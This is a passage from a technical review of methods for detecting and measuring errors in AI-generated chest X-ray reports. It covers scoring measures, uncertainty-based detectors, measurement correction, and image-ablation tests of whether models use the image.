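Neither score depends on the side of the body or the severity of the finding. If the image showed a nodule at the base of the left lung, "nodule in the right upper lung" would still earn full credit. RadRef also doesn't use the boxes, so for a grounded report it can support the finding but not its location.

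#### How well it agrees with radiologists

On ReXVal, RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs and ranked 73.1% of those correctly, about the same rate as RadFact. If a tie counts as half right, agreement falls to 64.3%. RadRef did comparatively well on omissions, at 70.2%.

Among pairs of reports to which it gave different scores, RadRef-FF ranked 86.7% correctly by number of false findings, the highest figure for any measure in the comparison. But the 61.8% coverage applies to the main score, not to RadRef-FF, which is a small whole number and often the same for both reports. Its Kendall correlation of 0.32, which takes ties into account, implies that it separated only about a fifth to a quarter of the pairs. Counting ties as half right lowers the 86.7% to roughly 57% to 59%.

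Schwartz and colleagues also tested whether RadRef uses the image by scoring each report against another patient's X-ray. A measure that ignored the image would have given the same result with either X-ray. Over 20 random reassignments, agreement with the correct X-rays was 4.1 standard deviations above the average for the swapped ones. The linear classifier from 2023 would have ranked any two sentences the same way after the swap. RadRef's scores therefore depend on the X-ray, although its beliefs about a particular finding can still be wrong.

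A harder test was the study in which two radiologists marked errors in 100 generated reports and the 100 original reports for the same X-rays, without knowing which was which. RadRef agreed with them on which report was better for 63.0% of the X-rays. When it ranked the two reports by omissions, its correlation with the radiologists' average count was 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the radiologists.

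RadRef did much worse at finding false statements in the generated reports. Its main score ranked 50.1% of pairs correctly by one radiologist's counts and 51.9% by the other's, no better than chance. RadRef-FF reached 53.4% and 61.7%, and only the second was significantly above chance. CRIMSON scored about 76% on the same reports, so there was more to detect than RadRef found.

### Questioning the generator

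Other methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the draft. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) does this by repeated sampling. The generator first writes a report with almost no randomness, then ten more with enough randomness to vary. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the first report, fully or in part, and RadFlag flags sentences with too little support. The team set the threshold on 300 reports so that the method would rarely flag correct sentences. For MedVersa, one of the two generators they tested, a sentence needed support from at least six of the ten reports to avoid a flag.

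On 208 other reports by MedVersa, 73% of the flagged sentences were unsupported according to the reference reports, but the flags caught only 28% of all unsupported sentences. The results for the second generator, RaDialog, were similar, at 71% and 24%. Deleting the flagged sentences from the MedVersa reports would reduce the share of unsupported sentences from about 37% to 31%.

The method is weaker for lung findings like the nodule. Of 123 unsupported sentences about the lungs, it flagged 24, along with 15 correct ones. It did much better on sentences about bones, tubes and other devices. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model is less confident when it is wrong. If the nodule appears in eight of ten MedVersa samples, the sentence passes even if the image shows no nodule. The researchers also used GPT-4 to count support and to decide which sentences were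 truly unsupported, so its mistakes may inflate the results. GPT-4's labels matched clinicians' labels for 84% of 547 sentences.

*ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the generator's internal states instead. For each token of a finding, it takes the 4,096 numbers that MedVersa computes in one of its middle layers. A small network trained on labelled examples combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1. Unlike RadFlag, this method requires access to the model's internal states, but it needs only one report per patient.

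Hardy and colleagues evaluated ReXTrust by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported finding gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one. Random scoring would give 0.5. ReXTrust reached 0.875, compared with 0.800 for RadFlag and 0.657 for a method that gathers evidence with separate image models, which they had to adapt from everyday pictures. The generator's internal states therefore contain useful information about its errors. ReXTrust was less accurate on pneumothorax, collapsed lung tissue and tubes than on pleural effusion.

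#### A verifier without the image

These results may not show that ReXTrust detects a mismatch between text and image, because a verifier that never receives the X-ray scored slightly higher in a similar test. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (Thomas, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes this verifier, a small language model that receives the reason for the examination, the imaging technique, any note on earlier studies and the draft up to the sentence in question. On drafts by MAIRA-2, two versions of the verifier reached AUROCs of 0.834 and 0.841, while a version of ReXTrust trained on MAIRA-2's internal states reached 0.819.

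A text-only verifier can do this well because some kinds of statement, such as MAIRA-1's reports of lung lesions, are wrong far more often than others. A verifier that assigns a high risk to every reported lung lesion will usually be right, but it gives a true nodule and a false one the same risk if the surrounding text is the same. A radiologist could use such warnings to decide which sentences to check first, but they are not evidence about what this patient's X-ray shows.

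A verifier also depends on how its training sentences were labeled. Thomas and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if a program found that the reference report entailed it, and that program had 80.0% accuracy on its own test. Hardy and colleagues had GPT-4o make a similar comparison. A verifier trained on such labels partly learns what radiologists tend to write down. If they seldom mention a minor finding, the verifier may learn to reject true sentences about that finding.

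Detectors that read a generator's internal states also do not transfer to other generators. When Thomas and colleagues applied the version of ReXTrust trained on MAIRA-2 to drafts by CheXagent-8B, its AUROC fell to 0.411. It classified every sentence as correct, and its accuracy was still 80.5% because most of the sentences were correct. The larger text-only verifier still had an AUROC of 0.754.

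### When the checker makes the same mistake

With all these methods, the checker may be wrong in the same cases as the generator. Suppose that none of 100 X-rays shows a nodule, but ten have a shadow that looks like one. A checker wrongly accepts "nodule" on five of those ten and correctly rejects it on the other 95 X-rays, so it catches 95% of false nodule statements made about X-rays chosen at random. But if the generator reports a false nodule only where it sees such a shadow, all its errors are on those ten X-rays, and the checker catches half of them.

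Methods that use the generator to check its own sentences are the most likely to miss errors that begin in the image encoder. If the encoder represents a shadow as a nodule, every sample starts from that misreading, and the generator's internal states may show no uncertainty. A separate image model can at least give a different result. But developers often train these models on the same few public datasets, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that the training data for the models in RadRef may have included MIMIC-CXR, the source of all their test cases.

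They also tried other models in place of MedGemma-27B. In the table below, AUROC measures how well each model separates findings the radiologist reported as present from those reported as absent. "Confident" means a belief of at most ¼ or at least ¾.

| Model questioned about the X-ray | AUROC | Confident beliefs (%) | Pairs ranked correctly on ReXVal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.824 | 55.2 | 73.1 |
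| Lingshu-32B | 0.696 | 36.2 | 68.6 |
| RadVLM-7B | 0.878 | 6.5 | 60.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.587 | 37.8 | 43.3 |

All the image models were scored by the same rule, so the differences come from the models. The intervals are wide, and the gap between the first two could be due to chance, but MedGemma-4B clearly does worse than MedGemma-27B. RadVLM-7B was the best at telling present findings from absent ones, but the probabilities it assigned rarely fell below ¼ or rose above ¾, so few claims could receive credit.

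For findings that a candidate report asserted and the reference denied, MedGemma-4B's average belief was 0.746, so RadRef would have treated a typical false finding as probably present with that model. The average was 0.402 for Lingshu-32B and 0.302 for MedGemma-27B. All three averages are above ¼, so RadRef-FF would not count a false finding whose belief was average for the model used.

The image model can also reject true statements. With MedGemma-27B as the image model, 23.4% of radiologists' reports on 500 other X-rays scored below zero, which is worse than a report with no information. Schwartz and colleagues did not have these cases reviewed, so some of the reports may contain real errors. But that share differed by 15.4 percentage points between MedGemma-27B and Lingshu-32B, which suggests that many of the low scores come from the image model.

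None of this directly measures how often a generator and a checker share an error. ReXVal can't, because no generator wrote its false findings. RadRef's main score was worse at ranking false findings in the study of generated reports, as shared errors would predict, but so was RadFact, which doesn't look at the image. A more direct test would take X-rays on which a generator had reported a false finding, and compare how often the checker accepts that finding and a random false one.

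*Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026) also tests whether a claim depends on the image region it refers to. It counts a claim as a hallucination if it is false or if hiding that region makes no difference. The second condition can expose a nodule that the generator reported from learned patterns rather than from the image. It would not expose one that came from misreading a shadow, because that claim does depend on the region. To catch that error, the checker still has to recognize that the shadow is not a nodule.

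## Statements that have no region to point to

A test that masks the image region linked to a claim works only if the claim has such a region. Many sentences in a radiology report have none, and others have one that shows only part of the claim. For example, a box can correctly mark the effusion in "The effusion has grown" but can't show that it has grown.

| Kind of statement | Example | What can check it |
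|---|---|---|
| Absent finding | No pneumothorax | A search of every place where it could be |
| Normal anatomy | The lungs are clear | A search for any abnormality in the lungs |
| Diffuse finding | The bones have lost density | A judgement of the whole image |
| Change | The effusion has grown | The earlier image |
| Finding on another view | Compressed vertebra | The side view |
| Measurement | The breathing tube ends 4.5 cm above the carina | Two landmarks and the scale of the image |
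| Interpretation | The opacity suggests pneumonia | Symptoms, laboratory tests, later images |

### Absent findings, normal anatomy and diffuse findings

The MAIRA-2 protocol distinguishes negative statements that name a place, such as "No left apical pneumothorax", from those that don't, such as "No pneumothorax", but gives neither kind a box. A box around the top of the left lung would only show where to look. A reader has to search everywhere a finding could be to confirm that it is absent, whereas seeing it in one place is enough to confirm that it is present.

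False denials are therefore easy to overlook. Suppose the X-ray in the invented case also shows a small pneumothorax beside the broken rib, which the radiologist has reported and boxed, but the draft still reads "No pneumothorax". RadFact's logical precision and recall both fall from 3/4 to 2/4, and spatial recall falls from 2/3 to 2/4. Spatial precision stays at 1/3 and grounding precision at 1/2 because both count only generated sentences that have boxes, so a developer who looked only at these two scores would see no change.

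In one of the ungrounded reports that Bannur and colleagues reviewed, MAIRA-2 wrote that there was no focal consolidation. But the radiologist had described an ill-defined opacity in the right lower lobe, which the reviewers took to be a consolidation, and an earlier report had already noted an opacity at the base of that lung.

For a new patient, a statement that a finding is absent needs a check that covers the whole image. RadRef does this by crediting the statement only if its image models give the finding a probability below ¼. MedGrounder can't check such statements, because its correct output for "No pneumothorax" is no box, whether or not the sentence is true.

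Checking every denial can produce mostly false alarms when the finding is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and the report generator always denies it. A separate detector that finds 90% of the pneumothoraces and wrongly reports one on 10% of the other images would catch 18 of the 20 false denials, but it would also flag 98 correct denials. About five in six warnings would be false alarms. That may be acceptable for a dangerous finding, but less so when the same check is run for dozens of minor ones.

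Statements that something is normal are broader still, since "the lungs are clear" rules out nodules, consolidation and much else. In one GR-Bench case, MAIRA-2 described the diaphragm as smooth, but it was irregular. The reviewing radiologist took the irregularity as a sign of a small abnormality at the base of the left lung. In another case, the draft described the bones as intact, but the reference report described healed fractures.

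Diffuse findings are present on the image but too widespread for a useful box. For PadChest-GR, Coelho de Castro and colleagues ruled out boxes covering more than half of the image, as in the MAIRA-2 protocol. Osteopenia (reduced bone density) appears in 13 of the dataset's images and has one box, and kyphosis (forward curvature of the spine) appears in 103 and has eight. But the rule doesn't separate the categories cleanly. "Air trapping", which tends to affect large parts of both lungs, has 316 boxes on 225 images. A missing box is therefore weak evidence about whether a diffuse finding is real. A radiologist or a classifier for that finding has to check the whole image.

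### Comparisons and views the model never received

A statement that a finding has changed, or has stayed the same, needs evidence from two images. When an earlier X-ray is available, the MAIRA-2 protocol has annotators box such a finding on both images. The MAIRA-2 model draws boxes only on the current frontal image, so its boxes can support the presence of an effusion but not its growth. They also cannot support a finding that is visible only from the side.

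Bannur and colleagues tested where unsupported statements of these kinds come from by removing inputs from a slightly earlier version of MAIRA-2. In one experiment they removed the earlier image, its report and the Comparison section, which states whether the radiologist consulted earlier studies. In the other they removed the side view and the Technique section, which lists the views taken. For each experiment, they tested two models without these inputs, one trained without them and one that had learned to use them. The tests covered 2,181 MIMIC-CXR cases with an earlier study and 1,116 with a side view.

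| Condition | Reports that mention a comparison (%) | Reports that mention a side view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs present | 85.6 | 39.6 |
| Inputs removed in training and testing | 75.8 | 36.1 |
| Inputs removed only in testing | 38.6 | 5.1 |
| Radiologists' reports on the same cases | 91.8 | 35.6 |

The model that never received an earlier study still made comparisons at close to the dataset's background rate of 75%, although the radiologists' rate on these cases was higher. The model without side views mentioned them in 36.1% of its reports, almost exactly as often as the radiologists did.

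This follows from the next-word training described earlier. A model needs the inputs to learn when such phrases are appropriate, and without them it learns only how common the phrases are. About 64% of the MIMIC-CXR training examples had an earlier study and 61% had a side view, so the full model saw examples with and without each input and could learn that comparisons go with an earlier study. Removing the inputs in testing then made it mention comparisons far less often.

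The alternative is to correct the output, for instance by deleting words such as "unchanged". But a filter that uses only the text cannot distinguish invented comparisons from true ones, and deleting both would remove information that a doctor following an effusion needs. The experiments support giving the model the material that the radiologist used during training. A filter may still be useful when a patient has no earlier study, because then every comparison is unsupported. When the full model was given neither the earlier study nor the Comparison section, it made comparisons in 38.6% of its reports, when the figure should have been close to zero.

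Training the model with these inputs also made it depend on them. Its mean F1 over the 14 disease labels was 43.7% with all inputs present but fell to 35.8% without the earlier study and the Comparison section, below the 39.3% of the model trained without them. A hospital that often lacks earlier studies would get fewer invented comparisons from the full model, but poorer disease detection.

The lower rates also don't prove that the model was using the images. When a version was trained with the Technique section but without side views, 38.2% of its reports mentioned a side view, presumably because the section listed one. The full model still made comparisons in 72.9% of its reports when it had the Comparison section but not the earlier image and report. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that the model may rely on such shortcuts. They counted mentions of side views by searching for phrases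 such as "frontal and lateral", so the count includes sentences that only list the views taken. It would also miss a false finding that is visible only from the side if the sentence didn't name the view.

These experiments covered ordinary reports. The remedy was mostly unavailable for grounded reports, because about 96% of MAIRA-2's grounded training examples came from a collection with no linked earlier studies. The reports in that collection still mention change. A Comparison section may indicate when to make a comparison, but not what has changed. Similarly, 323 of the 629 statements of change in PadChest-GR are in studies with no linked earlier study.

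Such statements appeared in the output. In the review of 20 grounded reports, the radiologist had to correct "bilateral infiltrates have improved" for a patient with no earlier study. In another GR-Bench case, the Indication mentioned a previous pneumothorax. MAIRA-2 wrote that the pneumothorax had cleared and drew a box around the whole right lung, although it had no earlier image for comparison. The protocol would have excluded this sentence from annotation because it allows a resolved finding only if the earlier image is available.

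### Measurements

In one MIMIC-CXR case, the radiologist reported that a breathing tube ended about 3.7 cm from the carina. MAIRA-2 and Med-Gemini, a system from Google, both wrote 4.5 cm. Bannur and colleagues consider both figures invented because the models, like MAIRA-1, had no information about scale. MAIRA-2 receives every X-ray resized to 518 pixels on its shorter side, without the physical size of a pixel, so a box around the tube would not provide the scale needed to measure the distance in centimetres.

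Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactCheXcker*, measure the distance again with separate tools and correct the draft. Their system leaves the report generator unchanged and works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the draft and lists what to measure, such as the distance between the tube and the carina.
2. The system generates a short program for each measurement.
3. The program calls an image classifier to determine whether there is a breathing tube, and a locator to find the tip of the tube and the carina. It then converts the distance between the two points from pixels to centimetres.
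4. GPT-4o mini puts the new value into the report, or removes the statement if the classifier found no tube.

If the points are Δx pixels apart horizontally and Δy vertically, and each pixel is sₓ by s_y millimetres, the distance is

d = √[(sₓΔx)² + (s_yΔy)²].

For example, two points 250 pixels apart vertically and 20 horizontally are 3.5 cm apart if the pixel size is 0.14 mm. The pixel size comes from the image file's metadata, which report generators normally don't receive. A fixed rule then classifies the tube as correctly placed if the distance is between 3 and 7 cm. Heiman and colleagues wrote this rule themselves because GPT-4o mini could not reliably tell whether a number was above or below a threshold.

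They tested the system on drafts that 11 report generators wrote for the MIMIC-CXR test set. In that set, 182 of the 2,288 studies had reports that mentioned a breathing tube. On average, 78% of the measurements in the generated reports were about breathing tubes. The table gives averages over the 11 generators and the results for MAIRA-2.

| Score | All 11, before | All 11, after | MAIRA-2, before | MAIRA-2, after |
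|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error in distance (cm) | 1.93 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Precision for the presence of a tube | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Recall for the presence of a tube | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy for correct placement | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The error fell for 10 of the 11 generators. The exception, RadFM, mentioned only 5% of the tubes, so its result is based on very few cases. Heiman and colleagues describe the average change as a 135% improvement, which is the old error divided by the new one, minus one. The error itself fell by about 58%.

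The last row matters most for the patient. Before correction, MAIRA-2 was no better at telling correctly placed tubes from misplaced ones than giving the same answer every time. The evaluation assumed that a tube was correctly placed if the draft mentioned it without commenting on its placement. So a draft could give a tube's position to a tenth of a centimetre and still not help anyone decide whether to move it.

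Recall didn't change because the system only edits drafts that already mention a tube. When Heiman and colleagues ran it on every report, it added tubes the drafts had missed, but precision became 0.57 for all 11 generators. That is the tube classifier's own precision, because its decisions had in effect replaced those of the drafts. MAIRA-2's precision fell from 0.63 as a result.

The locator's distances were off by 0.94 cm on average, enough to put a tube near either limit in the wrong category. Radiologists reviewed 20 failures and attributed 12 to confusion with another tube, seven to a carina hidden by haze and one to a rotated image. A reader could catch many such failures if the report showed the two points the program measured between. Those points would also be better evidence for a distance than a box around the whole tube. The experiments covered only breathing tubes, so they provide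 no evidence about other measurements, such as nodule size.

### Interpretations such as pneumonia

An X-ray can show an opacity but often not its cause. In one MIMIC-CXR report, a patient with fever was X-rayed to check for pneumonia. The radiologist described opacities at the base of the right lung and wrote that they might be collapsed tissue or an infection, depending on the clinical circumstances. A box on the image can support the statement that there are opacities, but deciding between the two explanations requires the patient's symptoms, laboratory tests or a later X-ray.

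The grounded format removes most statements that have no image region to point to before any check begins. Bannur and colleagues used GPT-4 to split the MIMIC-CXR reports. One example in its instructions describes opacities that "may indicate diffuse bronchopneumonia", and the sample answer keeps only the opacities. As a result, only 3.4% of the pneumonia mentions survived the split (95% interval 1.2% to 6.7%). Coelho de Castro and colleagues also ignored pneumonia labels when making PadChest-GR, because the diagnosis depends on clinical context.

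Leaving out interpretations keeps the sentences closer to what the image can show, but a grounded report may then not answer the doctor's question. RadFact scores ordinary reports only after splitting them, so a high logical precision is not evidence that a system's diagnoses are sound.

Some interpretations are still included when they are worded like observations. In the review of 20 reports, one MAIRA-2 draft listed evidence of a cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal). The image showed surgical clips in the abdomen, and the radiologist changed the sentence to "prior abdominal surgery". A box around the clips would have been correct for either wording.

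### How many sentences have a box

Of the 10,459 sentences in PadChest-GR, about 6,210 (59%) have at least one box. Another 33% are negative, and the remaining 8% describe abnormalities that neither radiologist boxed. In the abnormal studies alone, about 72% of sentences have at least one box.

These figures are probably higher than they would be for radiology reports in general. Reports in PadChest-GR seldom have more than one negative sentence, whereas a US report may rule out several conditions one by one. The dataset also leaves out interpretations and studies that needed a side view.

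Bannur and colleagues don't give a count for GR-Bench, but their scores allow a rough estimate. As calculated earlier, MAIRA-2's drafts entailed about 38% of the boxed reference sentences, while logical recall over all sentences was 72.8%. If s is the share of reference sentences with boxes, and the drafts entailed every sentence without one, then

0.38s + (1 − s) = 0.728,

which gives s = 0.44. If the drafts entailed only 90% of the sentences without boxes, the share would be about one third. In one GR-Bench report that Bannur and colleagues reproduce, six of the eight sentences describe normal anatomy or rule something out.

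## Whether the marked region is what the model relied on

A box can be in the right place even if the model didn't use the image to write the sentence. For example, a language model could write the findings from the clinical history alone, and an accurate locator could then add boxes to the finished text. For a patient with heart failure who is short of breath, the language model might write "Enlarged heart" and "Bilateral pleural effusions". Both findings are common in such patients, so the sentences will often be true, and when they are, the locator will box the findings correctly.

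Suppose a system writes the same ten sentences, each with a box, whichever patient's X-ray it is given, and one patient's reference report confirms six of them. Grounding precision, which counts only the confirmed sentences, is 100%, and spatial precision is 60%. But the system's reliance on the image, meaning how much a statement would change if the evidence for it were removed or replaced, is zero.

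Such a system would be easy to build, because a locator like Zhang and colleagues' can add boxes to any finished report, even one written by a program that never received the image.

How to treat the four unconfirmed sentences depends on how the locator was trained. If it learned only from phrases that were true of the image, it will probably mark where the finding usually occurs, such as the base of the lung for an effusion. The checker built by Mahmood and colleagues can reject false phrases because it was also trained on false findings. In *CURE*, Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) gave MAIRA-2's phrase-grounding mode the names of 38 parts of the chest, such as "left clavicle", with 300 images for each. The model often just repeated the name and added coordinates, as its instructions require, so the wording of its output can come entirely from the prompt.

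Conversely, MAIRA-2's word "nodule" may depend on a real spot in the image while the box lands somewhere else, because the model writes the word before the box's coordinates.

### Removing or replacing the image

To measure reliance, researchers change the image and check whether the output changes. The simplest test removes the image or replaces it with a black one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, tested seven models this way on three sets of yes-or-no questions about medical images. With no image, 60.4% of the answers matched those given with the real image, and with a black image, 57.3% did. Without the real image, the models still gave their chosen answer an average probability of about 0.79, compared with 0.87 when they had it.

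The agreement figures are less alarming than they seem, because the models answered "yes" about half the time with the real image, and two unrelated sets of answers would therefore agree on about 50% of the questions. The observed agreement is roughly seven to ten points above chance, though this estimate is imprecise because it averages over models and datasets. The models' high confidence is more worrying, since a user would get little warning that the image was missing.

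A blank image is also unlike anything in a model's training data, so the output may change simply because the input is strange. The result can therefore depend on how researchers remove the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of removing it on 400 medical questions. The models included Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and a version of it trained further on medical images with questions. The table gives the accuracy of these two models in per cent.

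| Model | Real image | Blank image | Shuffled pieces of the image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Version with further medical training | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 |

The first model loses 13.0 points and the second 12.5 when the image is replaced with a blank one, which suggests that they rely on the image about equally. When the image is left out entirely, the first loses 22 points and the second only 4. Measured reliance therefore depends on the test, so any figure for it needs to name the test used.

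Another patient's image avoids this problem because it is a normal input. For this reason, Patel and Liu (2026) used one in *BrainDiff* to test a system that compares two brain MRI examinations of the same patient. Setting the image input to zero lowered the report score by 0.062, whereas substituting another patient's scans lowered it by 0.039. Using only the zeroed input would have made the scans' influence on the score look about 60% larger.

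A weakness of swapping images is that it changes everything in the image at once, as Gurram (2026) points out in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*. If a sentence about an effusion disappears after a swap, the cause may be the missing effusion, or it may be a difference in the patient's size, the type of scanner or a pacemaker. If the second patient also has an effusion, the sentence should stay. Wu and colleagues found that 61.9% of answers given with random images matched the original answers, but some of those answers may have been correct for both images.

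To test whether a model relied on a region, a researcher has to hide that region and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The test also needs a control, because any patch on an X-ray can disturb a model. Suppose a model gives the sentence about the nodule a probability of 0.60. The probability falls to 0.40 when a grey patch covers the nodule's box, and to 0.42 when a patch of the same size covers another part of the lungs. Only 0.02 of the first drop is then due to what was in the box, although without the control the full drop of 0.20 would suggest strong reliance.

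Even with a control, hiding a region can fail to reveal that the model relied on it. An enlarged heart may still be recognizable from its uncovered edge, and fluid in the lungs may still suggest heart failure when the heart is hidden. The control also has to be a fair match, because a patch over empty background would disturb the model less than one over the lungs and make the marked region look more important than it is.

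### Heatmaps compared with hidden patches

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) describes a test of this kind for heatmaps that accompany yes-or-no answers, rather than boxes in reports. The heatmaps come mostly from attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Developers often overlay such heatmaps in colour on the X-ray to explain an answer. Unlike MAIRA-2's boxes, the heatmaps are not part of the model's output text.

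The audit covered MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions, along with Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-Rad and the chest X-ray model CheXagent-2-3b. Two conventional classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, served as controls. Sadanandan and Behzadan first compared the heatmaps with radiologists' annotations:

- **Boxes on 637 PadChest cases.** For the original MedGemma, the radiologist's box had an overlap score of 0.037 with the hottest part of the heatmap. The same box shifted to another position scored 0.042, and a random distant box scored 0.052.
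- **Exact outlines on 643 CheXlocalize cases.** No heatmap method placed more than 22% of its total weight inside the outline for any of the vision-language models tested.

A heatmap could differ from a radiologist's box and still correctly show what the model used. To test this, they divided each PadChest image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and hid the 256 patches one at a time. For each patch they recorded

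δ = m(original image) − m(image with the patch hidden),

where m is the margin by which the model prefers its answer. A large δ means that the answer depended on that patch. They then ranked the patches by attention and by δ and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Qwen3-VL needed a coarser grid of 64 patches to fit in memory.

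| Model | Correlation | 95% interval | Effect of hiding that lay in the radiologist's box (%) | Attention that lay in the box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 14.8 | 8.7 |
| MedGemma-4B, a few layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 3.1 | 19.8 |
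| LLaVA-Rad | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

The MedGemma rows cover 474 of the 637 cases, and the other two rows cover all of them. In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. LLaVA-Rad has a positive correlation, but it relied very little on the image, so its heatmap had little to match. Hiding patches inside the radiologists' boxes had almost no effect on it, and in related work by the same researchers, 99.1% of its answers were the same when it received only the text.

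The negative correlations are real but weak. Even the strongest, −0.168, means that one ranking explains less than 3% of the variation in the other. On another collection, VinDr-CXR, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. The heatmaps therefore contain almost no information about which patches matter, but these results don't show that they point away from the evidence. Hiding single patches also underestimates the importance of large findings, because most of an enlarged heart remains visible when one patch is hidden.

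Both classifiers' heatmaps matched the correct CheXlocalize outlines significantly better than shuffled ones, which suggests that the outline test can detect good localization. However, the difference between the classifiers and the language models is smaller than this result implies. One classifier placed 20.9% of its heatmap's weight inside the outlines, while the highest figure for MedGemma was 21.4%. Sadanandan and Behzadan report patch-hiding correlations only for the vision-language models, so it is unclear how the classifiers would have done on that test, which bears most directly on reliance.

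CheXagent doesn't provide the attention needed for a heatmap, so its test compared the effect of hiding the radiologist's whole box with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box lowered the model's margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random region. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, with an interval that includes zero. The same model can therefore rely on the right region in one dataset without showing any sign of doing so in another.

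The audit also affects how to read older comparisons between heatmaps and annotations. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, tested eight medical models on about 28,000 questions and found that their attention matched the annotated regions less closely than it did on everyday photographs. They did not hide any regions, because that would have required many more runs of each model. If attention is a poor guide to what a model uses, their result does not show that the models ignored the annotated regions.

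### Erasing a finding, with a matching control

A grey patch is a cue to the model that something has been covered. In November 2026, Gurram used a more realistic edit: a program erases a lesion and fills the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, the program makes an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and leaves the lesion intact. A second control fills a ring that starts two pixels outside the lesion, to test whether a model reacts to an edit near the lesion rather than to the lesion's absence.

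The main score is the difference between two rates:

gap = P("absent" or referral | lesion erased) − P("absent" or referral | control edit).

A referral means the model passes the case to a human. A model that always answers "absent" scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit. A high score therefore requires the model to distinguish an erased lesion from an intact one, which it cannot do just by becoming more cautious.

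Gurram tested nine leading general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 507 cases from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and other imaging. The models detected 83% to 89% of real lesions. They still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the lesions after erasure, and their gaps ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. MedScope-4B, a much smaller model that Gurram trained on edited images, reported 9.6% of the erased lesions and had a gap of 0.758.

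However, the lesions may not have been fully erased. Two trainee physicians read a sample of the images without knowing which had been edited. In 54.7% of their readings of erased images, they still considered the finding present. Some of the models' apparently false answers may therefore have been reasonable responses to signs the program left behind. The colonoscopy images are the strongest evidence, because the physicians' readings of them suggested that the erasure had worked. The leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, compared with 1% for MedScope-4B.

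The chest X-ray evidence is weaker. A low rate of false answers also doesn't guarantee good detection, as MedScope-4B missed all 48 pneumothoraces in a separate collection. Gurram traced the failure to too few pneumothorax cases in training, and a retrained version found 53 of 100 in new patients. The study used questions such as "Is there a polyp?", so it did not test whether a model would describe an erased finding without being asked, or draw a box for it.

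### When earlier text supplies the finding

A report generator usually has more text to work from, including its own earlier sentences, than a model answering a yes-or-no question. This text can make the next sentence easy to predict without the image.

Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, measured how much a report weakens a model's response to the image. They asked MedGemma-27B 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then repeated the questions with a different X-ray, nearly always from the same patient. The swap changed 4.26% of the model's answers when it also had the original report, and 20.94% when it had no report. Similarity between the X-rays can't explain the lower figure, because the correct answer, judged by labels taken from the reports, changed in about 21% of the trials.

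With the report present, the few changes in the answer had little to do with the finding in question. In an earlier version of the test, the answer changed in 4.3% of trials where the new X-ray had a different correct answer and in 4.8% of trials where the correct answer was the same. In a smaller test, a warning that the report might be wrong or describe another image made almost no difference.

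Following the report is not always a mistake, since a radiologist's report on the same study is usually right. Giving the model that report is an extreme case, because report generators normally receive only an earlier one. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also note that replacing the whole image measures how sensitive the model is to the image, not whether it used the correct region.

*Rethinking Radiology Report Generation* (Cheng and Subramanian, 2026) tested report generation itself and found that a model relies less on the image as the text before the current sentence grows. As Yang and colleagues describe the experiment, the difference between results with the real image and with a blank one narrowed as the model received more of the preceding report. This is not necessarily a fault, because the earlier sentences may contain information that came from the image. If the report already mentions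 fluid on both sides and congested vessels, an enlarged heart is a sensible guess.

Relying on earlier sentences becomes a problem when one of them is false. If a draft begins by wrongly reporting a large effusion, the next sentence may describe collapsed lung beneath it because the two often occur together in reports. Both sentences could have boxes at the base of the lung, and a reader might take the second as independent support for the first. The experiment did not measure boxes, but MAIRA-2 also writes its sentences in one continuous sequence, so it could have the same weakness.

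Patel and Liu estimated how much of BrainDiff's report score comes from the images. BrainDiff takes two brain MRI examinations and the report on the earlier one, then describes what has changed. It does not mark its findings with boxes on the images. The score is the F1 for medical terms and the relations between them, measured on 1,444 pairs of examinations.

| Earlier report | Patient's own scans | Another patient's scans | Difference |
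|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | 0.3837 | 0.3450 | 0.0387 |
| Withheld | 0.2600 | 0.2057 | 0.0544 |

They also scored one patient's reference report against another's, which gave 0.2471. This is the score that reports get just because they use similar language and describe similar findings. The full score then splits into three parts:

0.3837 = 0.2471 (similarity between any two reports) + 0.0979 (earlier report) + 0.0387 (patient's own scans).

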